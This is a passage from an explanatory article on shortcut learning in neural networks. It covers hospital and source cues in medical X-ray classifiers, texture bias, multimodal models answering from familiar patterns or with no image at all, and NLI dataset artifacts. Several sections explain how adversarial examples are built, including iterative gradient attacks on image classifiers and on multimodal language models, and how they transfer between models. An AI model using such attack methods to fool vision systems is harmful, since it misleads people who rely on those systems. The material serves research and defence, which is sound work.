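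| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital didn't help predict the label, and the network did as well in Indiana as on the ordinary test. Its score rose on the ordinary test and fell in Indiana when the rates were unequal. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because they include only 39 pneumonia cases.

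Training at a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers realised only after looking through the images themselves.

### COVID-19 detectors

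Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive examples from one source and negative examples from another, so any difference between the sources matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way, with positive images largely from figures in scientific publications and negative images from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain.

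Maps of the influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often left/right markers, image edges and shoulder position. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

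DeGrave and colleagues also found that testing a model at a new hospital can fail to reveal some shortcuts. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from both sources. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both sources, a model can use it and still pass the test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

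How a dataset is put together affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular dataset made by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A dataset without this shortcut can still contain others. One of the three was a source of DeGrave's Spanish X-rays, and networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

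### Texture and shape

Besides cues outside the object, a network can use a property of the object itself that people treat as secondary. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and their co-authors (2018) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface pattern of another. A standard network, ResNet-50, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% for the cat picture, and its next two guesses were a lemur and a black swan.

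The researchers then counted how often people and networks chose the shape or the texture, ignoring answers that matched neither. People chose the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50 about 22%. The same network reached 81% after training on pictures with randomised textures, so its architecture allowed it to use shape. Later networks have closed most of the gap. Google's ViT-22B, a 2023 network with 22 billion weights, chose the shape 87% of the time.

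The experiment shows that networks and people weigh the evidence differently, which matters for drawings, silhouettes and pictures with damaged fine detail. It does not show that using texture is always a mistake, because elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant in ordinary photographs. A network with a high shape score may still use other shortcuts, such as the tag and the hospital.

### Models trained without labels

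All of these classifiers learned from labelled pictures. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that shortcuts are also widespread in unsupervised learning, which finds structure in data without labels. Developers often build other systems on top of an unsupervised model, and those systems can inherit its faults.

### Counting legs without looking

Multimodal language models can answer questions about a picture from general knowledge instead of from the picture itself. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five leading models of the time on pictures of familiar subjects with small changes, such as a bird with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly, but averaged 17% on the altered ones, and only 2% on those that changed the number of an animal's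 legs. About 76% of their answers about the altered pictures would have been correct for the normal version.

A simple classifier that read the output of such models' image-processing component got the leg question right 95% of the time, so the models' errors were not simply a failure to detect the extra leg. Removing the background from the pictures raised the models' accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene prompted the familiar answer.

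In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with newer models and an easier test. They made 554 pairs of pictures, one normal and one altered, mostly with small numbers to count, and checked each by hand. People who saw each picture for a few seconds got 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones right. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% and 49.5%. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 dropped from 96.9% to 47.5%, while the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, still got 64.6% of the altered pictures right. Of all the errors on altered pictures, 77% gave the usual number, whereas ordinary miscounting would have produced a wider spread of answers. Models missed a removed part more often than an added one.

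Warning the models that some pictures might be altered raised their average score by only 4.3 points. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning for the main test, which may have hurt the models' scores. Turning it on for four open models added 3.8 points on average, so the lack of reasoning does not seem to be the main problem. The researchers did not try this with the two commercial models.

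The usual number is nearly always right for real rabbits, so this shortcut rarely matters in everyday use. It matters more when someone is looking for an exception. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on original and altered pictures from several fields. On the altered pictures, its accuracy fell from 93% to 15% for counting and from 61% to 32% for medical images, but rose from 73% to 85% for industrial ones. The problem depends on the subject as well as the model.

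Newer models do well on ordinary vision tests. In November 2026, Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026) gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon an average score of 89.4% across five tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 86.5%. Roboflow does not present these as tests on altered pictures, and Sonnet 5's results show that a high score on normal pictures reveals little about how a model will do on altered ones.

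### Answers without an image

Some models answer questions about a picture when there is no picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, but attached no X-ray. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. When they asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it reported diseases more often than normal findings.

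The researchers also removed the images from six standard tests, and four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. Some of that accuracy came from lucky guesses. One of the tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 75% with the images could keep two-thirds of that score by guessing at random. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the images. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading multimodal model they tested, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck cannot explain this result, so the model must have inferred many of the answers from the wording of the questions and answer options.

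Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each test. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15% with the images, down from 62% on the full test and below the 20% expected from guessing randomly among five options. A model that ignored the images would score below chance, because the filter had kept the questions on which the text misled the models. On the remaining questions in a general academic test, GPT-5.1 scored 67%, down from 76%, so it clearly used those images. Asadi and colleagues claim that the usual scores don't show whether a model used the images or guessed, not that models never use images.

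### The Swedish mammography trial

Mammograms also contain possible shortcuts, including view markers, the scanner model and whether the examination was routine or prompted by a symptom. Yet AI did well in a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to breast-cancer screening with or without AI support (Gommers et al., 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and false alarms were no more common. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance.

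This is better evidence than a score on a held-out test, because it comes from ordinary clinical use and includes cancers that the screening missed. All the women were attending routine screening, so software that only recognised the type of examination could not have picked out those with cancer. The software must have supplied some useful information about the disease.

However, the trial measured how well radiologists and software did together, and a radiologist can overrule a bad suggestion. It also did not test whether the software relied partly on cues that happen to hold in the participating clinics, such as a link between a particular scanner and higher-risk patients. Researchers could test this by comparing the software's accuracy before and after a clinic replaces its scanners.

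## Why do tiny changes to an image fool a classifier?

Hospital markers and source tags are visible once someone looks for them, but image classifiers also react to changes that people can hardly see. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a varied set of photographs that AlexNet, an influential early image network, had classified correctly, and it then classified every one as an ostrich. The average change to a pixel was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file.

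To find such a change, the researchers looked for the smallest alteration *r* for which the network *f* gives a chosen wrong answer *l*:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* still between 0 and 1

Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. When random noise on handwritten digits was so strong that people could hardly read them, 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large left the digits easy to read but reduced accuracy to 0%.

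Later work usually fixes the size of the change in advance. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual two conditions for a successful attack on an image *x* whose right answer is *c*\*:

arg max<sub>*c*</sub> *p*(*c* | *x* + *δ*) ≠ *c*\* and ‖*δ*‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ *ε*

The first condition is that the classifier gives a wrong class the highest probability. The second limits how much the change *δ* can alter any single number in the image, since ‖*δ*‖<sub>∞</sub> is the largest such alteration. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, dogs and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The usual limit is *ε* = 8/255, which lets an attacker move each colour value up or down by at most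 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Nobody can try every change, so testers run a fixed set of strong attacks and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower the count. Most attacks resemble training in reverse, except that they change the image and keep the weights fixed. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the loss, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, trims any change that exceeds the permitted limit, and repeats.

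### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is mostly arithmetic. A linear classifier multiplies each input number *x<sub>i</sub>* by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and adds up the results. To lower the total, an attacker subtracts *ε* from every input with a positive weight and adds *ε* to every input with a negative one. Each of these steps lowers the score by *ε*|*w<sub>i</sub>*|, so together they lower it by

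*ε* Σ|*w<sub>i</sub>*| = *εmn*

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

Suppose the score is the log-odds of "cat", the average weight is 0.05, and the image is from CIFAR-10. With *ε* = 8/255, the attack lowers the score by 8/255 × 0.05 × 3,072, or about 4.82. A classifier that is 92% confident has log-odds of ln(0.92/0.08) = 2.44. After the attack the log-odds are −2.38, which is a confidence of about 8.5%. Each colour value contributes less than 0.002 to the shift on average, but all 3,072 contributions lower the score.

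Random noise has little effect on the same sum because each change has a random direction, so most of the effects cancel. The typical shift is then proportional to √*n* instead of *n*. With weights of equal size, the shift would be about 0.09, enough to lower the confidence from 92% to 91%.

Designers build neural networks largely from linear parts because those are easier to train. Although a whole network is not linear, Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated it as roughly linear around a given image. In a single step, they changed each pixel by *ε* in whichever direction raised the loss. On handwritten digits with *ε* = 0.25, this made a network misclassify 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

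The linear account also helps to explain transfer, which is when an adversarial example made for one model fools another. Szegedy and colleagues had found some transfer even between networks trained on separate halves of the data, though the rate among their digit classifiers ranged from 2% to 87%. If models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, shifting an image in a direction that fools one should fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier the examples they had made for a deep network. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

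However, the strict version of this account is false. A typical network divides the space of possible images into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions, and that the formula changes more often on the way to the adversarial version than in a random direction. Salvatore and colleagues add that attacks with many small steps work better than a single large one, which would not happen if one formula held throughout. Small effects can still add up when the formula changes, so this remains part of the explanation. But it does not explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns that are meaningless to people.

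### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

One possible reason is that those patterns help the network get the right answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

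E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] > 0

Here E means the average over all images. A feature is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each image:

E[min<sub>*δ*</sub> *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a small change to the image can make it misleading. For example, a faint stripe pattern might be slightly stronger in photographs of cats than in photographs of dogs, by less than an attacker is allowed to add. Empirical risk minimisation does not favour ears and tails over faint stripes.

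Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist by building a training set whose labels look wrong to people. They trained an ordinary network, took a picture of, say, a cat, and altered it slightly until the network classified it as a dog. They then labelled the picture "dog", although it still looked like a cat, and did the same with the rest of the training pictures. They trained a new network on only these altered pictures and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

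| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal pictures from part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new label fixed for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, even though its scores are lower. In that version every cat was given the same new label, so a network could learn that cat shapes mean "dog". If it had relied on this, it would have got nearly all the normal pictures wrong. It was right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned from the slight alterations, and the patterns in them must also occur in normal pictures of the class named by the new label.

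In the reverse experiment, the researchers made a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. Networks trained on it in the ordinary way were much harder to fool than usual, which shows that the vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method.

### The published replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to check these results, and *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarises the six comments. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but reproduced the main experiment with their own code.

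Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, looked for a less surprising explanation. An alteration that pushes a cat picture towards "dog" might contain a faint trace of ordinary dog features that a new network could learn from. In the version with random labels, Goh found that such traces could explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. Goh found no sign of this effect in the version with fixed labels, where the visible shapes point strongly to the wrong class.

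Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran altered pictures so that one network got them wrong while ten others, trained on the same task, still got them right. These examples fooled their target 98.6% of the time. They fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard adversarial examples. Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelling experiment with these examples. The new network scored 2.5% on normal pictures, so it had learned nothing useful from the alterations and had instead learned to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels.

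Another of Nakkiran's examples had no fragile features to learn. The task was to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule solves this task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 on the scale used. But when a network was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test picture. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels.

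In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers agreed that adversarial examples can also be bugs and said they had never meant to deny it. They noted that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer between networks and that a new network learned nothing from them, which fits their view that transfer comes from shared features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates adversarial examples that come from features from those that are bugs.

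The size of the effect depends on how the experiment is set up. With standard attacks limited to 8/255, Nakkiran's new network classified 23.7% of normal pictures correctly, while 40.4% of its answers were the shifted label that training had paired with the visible shape. So it had learned from both the fragile features and the shapes, but more from the shapes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of the fragile features are small parts of features that people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker can easily alter.

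Fragile features complicate the idea of a spurious correlation. The link between a metal token and pneumonia disappears at another hospital, but a faint pattern typical of cats could be just as typical in photographs of cats taken anywhere. If so, the correlation is not spurious in ordinary use, and relying on it causes no errors until someone tampers with the picture. Since a shortcut is a rule that fails when conditions change, this rule is a shortcut only if tampering counts as such a change.

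### How much of image space counts as "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues start from the set of all images, including meaningless ones, that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 90%. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. The cat manifold contains photographs of cats, but it may also contain many images that no person would recognise.

They explored the set by starting from random coloured noise and adjusting the pixels step by step until the network was more than 90% confident that it was looking at, say, a cat. After doing this many times, they measured in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. Their main measure is the participation ratio:

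*d* = (Σ*λ<sub>j</sub>*)² / Σ*λ<sub>j</sub>*²

Each *λ<sub>j</sub>* is the amount of variation in one direction. *d* is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line and 3,072 if it is spread evenly over all 3,072 directions.

The participation ratio was about 3,060 for a standard network with 94.78% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, and about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring images, was at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. A standard network trained on the larger images of ImageNet had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

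The next step links dimension to distance. A sheet of paper in a room leaves most points in the room far from it, whereas a block that nearly fills the room is close to everything. For a simplified manifold shaped like an ellipsoid with *d* dimensions, in a space of *D* dimensions, the average squared distance from a random image is roughly

(*D* − *d*)/6 + max{0, √(*d*/6) − *R*}²

where *R* is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The first term is about 510 when *d* is 10 and only 2 when *d* is 3,060. In the researchers' simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose. On this account, almost any picture of a dog is a short distance from something that the network classifies as a cat, and adversarial examples follow.

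The simplified model alone does not quite explain why such small changes work. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 moves an image a squared distance of 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3, which is much less than the model's 50. The measurements on real networks are more important. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks with different levels of robust accuracy and found that the more robust ones had manifolds of lower dimension. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold was about 600 for the networks with the lowest dimensions and close to zero for those with the highest.

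Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, about 25 times that of real photographs. For one network with 71% robust accuracy, a few of the images grown from noise looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from its lowest-dimensional manifolds. Images from a network with 43% robust accuracy still looked like noise.

These results show that a standard network confidently classifies a wide range of images in ways no person would accept. They are weaker evidence about the cause. The procedure starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident, so if a tiny change is enough, the final images are still nearly pure noise and will vary in almost every direction. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how easily the network is fooled. The comparison with people is also indirect, because the researchers measured the variety of real photographs,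 not of images that people would call a cat.

The three accounts largely answer different questions. The arithmetic explains how small changes can have a large total effect, the features explain why training makes a network sensitive to some of those changes, and the geometry describes the result. Salvatore and colleagues nevertheless present their geometric account as a rival to the other two. They argue that robust networks do more than ignore a few fragile features, because the whole manifold shrinks. Researchers have not agreed on a single explanation.

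### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It replaces the average loss on the training examples with the average of the worst losses that an attacker could cause:

min<sub>*f*</sub> E[max<sub>*δ*</sub> ℓ(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)]

For each batch, the training program attacks the current model to find a harmful change to every image, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Because the model keeps changing, the program has to make new attacks throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. For a linear classifier, this method amounts to subtracting *ε*Σ|*w<sub>i</sub>*| from the score for the right answer before computing the loss. A classifier trained this way can't do well by adding up thousands of weak cues whose total an attacker could reverse.

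Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, and the error rate under their one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Simpler remedies hardly helped. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, and combining the answers of twelve networks left it at 91.1%.

Classifiers are much harder to defend against stronger attacks and on more varied pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses results from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, to compare the accuracy of 186 defended models on unaltered pictures with that of undefended networks of the same or similar design.

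| Pictures and size limit | Defended models | Average ordinary accuracy | Average robust accuracy | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

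The best of the 98 models in the first row had a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It classified 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, so an attacker could still turn about a fifth of its right answers into wrong ones. The best undefended model reaches 99.5% on the same unaltered pictures. The models in the first row date from 2018 to 2024. CIFAR-10 is a very easy task by current standards.

The losses in the table are approximate because Bunzel estimated the undefended accuracy of about half of the models from a related network. Among only the models with an exact undefended match, the loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points and the others hardly change. Comparing each defended model with the best undefended one gives larger average losses, between 7.7 and 29.5 points, but these also include the effects of differences in design and training data.

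If Ilyas and colleagues are right, adversarial training should reduce accuracy somewhat, because it stops a network from using features that predict the label. But they do not think this loss is inevitable, and they give an artificial example in which one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In the early experiment with digits, adversarial training even lowered the error rate on ordinary images, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

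### Models that take pictures and text

Multimodal language models have the same weakness. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on 200 photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, classified 57% of the original photographs correctly and 13% of the altered ones. Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision-90B fell from 63.5% to 27%. The alterations were made to fool other models, so alterations designed for these two would probably lower their accuracy further.

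Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised accuracy on the altered photographs by only 5 points for Qwen and half a point for Llama. Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5, a smaller model whose developers had used adversarial training throughout, took an easier test with 30 possible answers instead of 1,000. It got 62% right on both the original and the altered photographs, and reasoning raised both scores to about 73%. McDonald and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps mainly when a model can already interpret the altered picture. Adversarial training again lowered accuracy on the original photographs, from 69.5% for the undefended version to 62%.

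A model that is more accurate on unaltered pictures is not necessarily harder to fool. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, found that a Llama 3.2 Vision model was less accurate than LLaVA-1.5 on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy when the pictures were altered to fool it.

All of these models are now old, and the figures may not apply to the leading commercial models of late 2026. When a company keeps its model's weights secret, an attacker also cannot calculate the effect of each pixel directly and has to rely on repeated queries or on attacks transferred from other models. But *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) still describes altered images as a persistent way to attack each new generation of vision systems.

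### Are people fooled too?

Some researchers object that the contrast with human vision is exaggerated. Elsayed and colleagues reported in 2018 that alterations designed to fool several networks also affected the answers of people who saw the pictures for only a fraction of a second. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that the alterations also influenced people who had plenty of time to look. For example, when asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered to make a network classify it as a cat somewhat more often than chance.

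These experiments suggest that at least some adversarial patterns carry information that human vision also picks up, which fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues better than the idea that they are all bugs. The difference between people and networks is then one of degree, but it is very large. People show a slight preference between two pictures, while a network can confidently call a dog an ostrich. Standard networks have a robust accuracy of around 0% at a size limit where people still recognise the object easily.

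The difference between what fools a model and what fools a person is smaller for models with adversarial training. McDonald and colleagues altered a picture of a football to try to make several models classify it as a cube. The undefended model called it a cube after changes that looked like noise and left the ball round. To fool the most robust model, the attack had to make the ball look more like a cube. A person might hesitate over that picture, so it is unclear whether the model's answer is a mistake.

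### The size limit as a standard

The football also shows a problem with defining robustness by a fixed size of change. The definition works only if no permitted change affects the right answer, which is a safe assumption at 8/255 but not at 64/255, the limit in that experiment. It also leaves out many changes that people would hardly notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change some colour values by far more than 8/255, especially along sharp edges, but the picture looks the same. A model could score well on the standard test and still fail on shifted, blurred or rotated pictures. Engstrom and colleagues agree that changes of a fixed size are a very small part of what a model should withstand.

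Wang and colleagues argue that robustness should not be equated with accuracy under any one attack. They propose a test that needs no attack, which measures whether the parts of a picture that most affect a model's output coincide with the picture's visible structure, such as its edges. Across 38 models, the test agreed with attack-based rankings on about 84% of pairs, where guessing would agree on half. This makes it a useful first check but not a replacement for attacks, and the researchers do not suggest that it should be one.

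The fixed limit does have one clear advantage. If moving every pixel by an invisible amount changes a network's answer even once, the network was not relying only on what people see in the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that good test scores do not show that models truly understand their tasks, and compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" that looks convincing on natural data. In the behavioural sense of understanding, that is a fair description of a network with 0% robust accuracy, because irrelevant changes can make its answers wrong. But the altered pictures almost never arise by chance. Someone has to search for them, as people have searched for ways to beat very strong Go programs. The same network may be reliable on every untampered photograph, which robust accuracy does not measure.

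## Which shortcuts do language models use on comprehension tests?

For years, a common test of whether a language model understood English was natural language inference (NLI). The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). One premise in SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 such pairs, is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." It comes with three hypotheses:

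| Hypothesis | Right answer |
|---|---|
| There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Entailment |
| A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Neutral |
| A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Contradiction |

The premises in SNLI are image captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for each premise. MNLI, a later collection, used the same procedure with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

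### Answers without the premise

Deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise should require reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It answered 67% of SNLI and 54% of MNLI correctly, whereas always giving the most common answer would score about 35%.

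The cues came from the crowd workers' habits. To contradict a premise quickly, they often added a word such as "no" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping. For neutral hypotheses they often added a purpose, like the bamboo seller's family. For entailments they replaced specific words with general ones. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample premise had two dogs running through a field and the sample entailment said that there were animals outdoors. "Animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment in the finished dataset.

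Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of the datasets. On one of the ten, it beat the best published result for models that read both sentences.

These results show that the datasets contained a shortcut, but a model that sees both sentences might not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* by rewriting premises so that the right answer changed. One hypothesis was that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. The original premise placed her in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis, and the new premise placed her in the Sahara. In a perturbation test like this one, researchers make a change with a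 known effect on the right answer and check whether the model responds correctly.

Srikanth and Rudinger chose pairs that a simple model had already solved, usually from the hypothesis alone, so a model that relied on the hypothesis would keep giving the old answer after the premise was edited. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, gave the new answer 75–90% of the time for seven of the eight kinds of edit, but only 42% of the time when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment. It had therefore learned to use the premise, although it sometimes still relied on cues in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and found that reliance on such cues varies with the task and the dataset.

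### Word overlap

A model can also use both sentences but ignore their structure. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model may get this right because it can interpret the passive, or because it treats any hypothesis made up of words from the premise as entailed. The second method gives the wrong answer when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test made of 30,000 such pairs. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest. Four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, were nearly always right where the rule worked. Where it failed, most of their scores were below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such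 as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

The training data, MNLI, favored the overlap rule, with 2,158 pairs that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contained a negation, so a model could learn to label such pairs as contradictions and still apply the overlap rule to everything else.

HANS is hard for people too. Crowd workers got 76% right and linguists 97%. But the crowd workers made about as many mistakes where the rule worked as where it failed, so the rule probably didn't mislead them.

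When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, three of the four models did very well on HANS. This suggests that the original data, more than the models' design, had caused the failure. The added pairs could also teach a new shortcut. When they included only passives that did not entail the hypothesis, BERT scored 0% on passives that did. *UNMASK* (2026) shows that BERT trained in the ordinary way still fails, scoring 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on HANS pairs with misleading overlap. Finding and countering its shortcuts raised its HANS score to 54.3%, with large differences between runs.

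### The word "not"

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT on a different task. The model reads a claim ("Google is not a harmful monopoly") and a reason ("People can choose not to use Google"), then chooses the unstated assumption that connects them. In this example, the options are that other search engines do not redirect to Google and that they all do. The best of 20 BERT runs scored 77%, close to the 80% average of people with no training in the task.

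In 64% of the items, only one of the two assumptions contained "not", and that assumption was right 61% of the time. Always choosing it and guessing on the remaining items would score about 57%, so "not" alone cannot explain BERT's result. But there were many other cues, and a BERT model given only the two assumptions, without the claim or the reason, reached 71%.

Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated, which made the other assumption the right one. Each cue in the assumptions now favoured the wrong answer as often as the right one. BERT's accuracy fell to 53% in its best run and to 50%, which is chance, on average. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The result supports that conclusion for BERT trained on these 1,210 arguments, but it does not show what BERT could learn from better data. Emily Bender and colleagues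 later used such findings in their stochastic-parrot argument.

### GPT-4 and a true but irrelevant clause

Larger models overcame some of these shortcuts. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 correctly answered all the HANS pairs in their main overlap category where the overlap was misleading. It got only 73.5% right when the hypothesis appeared word for word inside the premise but did not follow from it, as with the premise "The authors in front of the senators contacted the artists" and the hypothesis "The senators contacted the artists".

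The researchers also added a clause such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses in a sample of MNLI. The clause is always true, so it should not affect the answer, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score to 58.3%, and adding worked examples raised it to 67.3%. The test is somewhat unfair because a premise about something else gives no information about colours, so a careful person might also answer "neutral".

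In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) found that MNLI still distinguished larger models from smaller ones, but that the remaining mistakes of the best model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, were rarely clear errors. All 40 of the MNLI mistakes they examined involved some ambiguity, and people often disagreed about the answer. None of the six models they tested exceeded 70% on the hardest part of ANLI, a 2020 dataset for which people deliberately wrote hypotheses that fooled strong models.

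### Deleting the nouns

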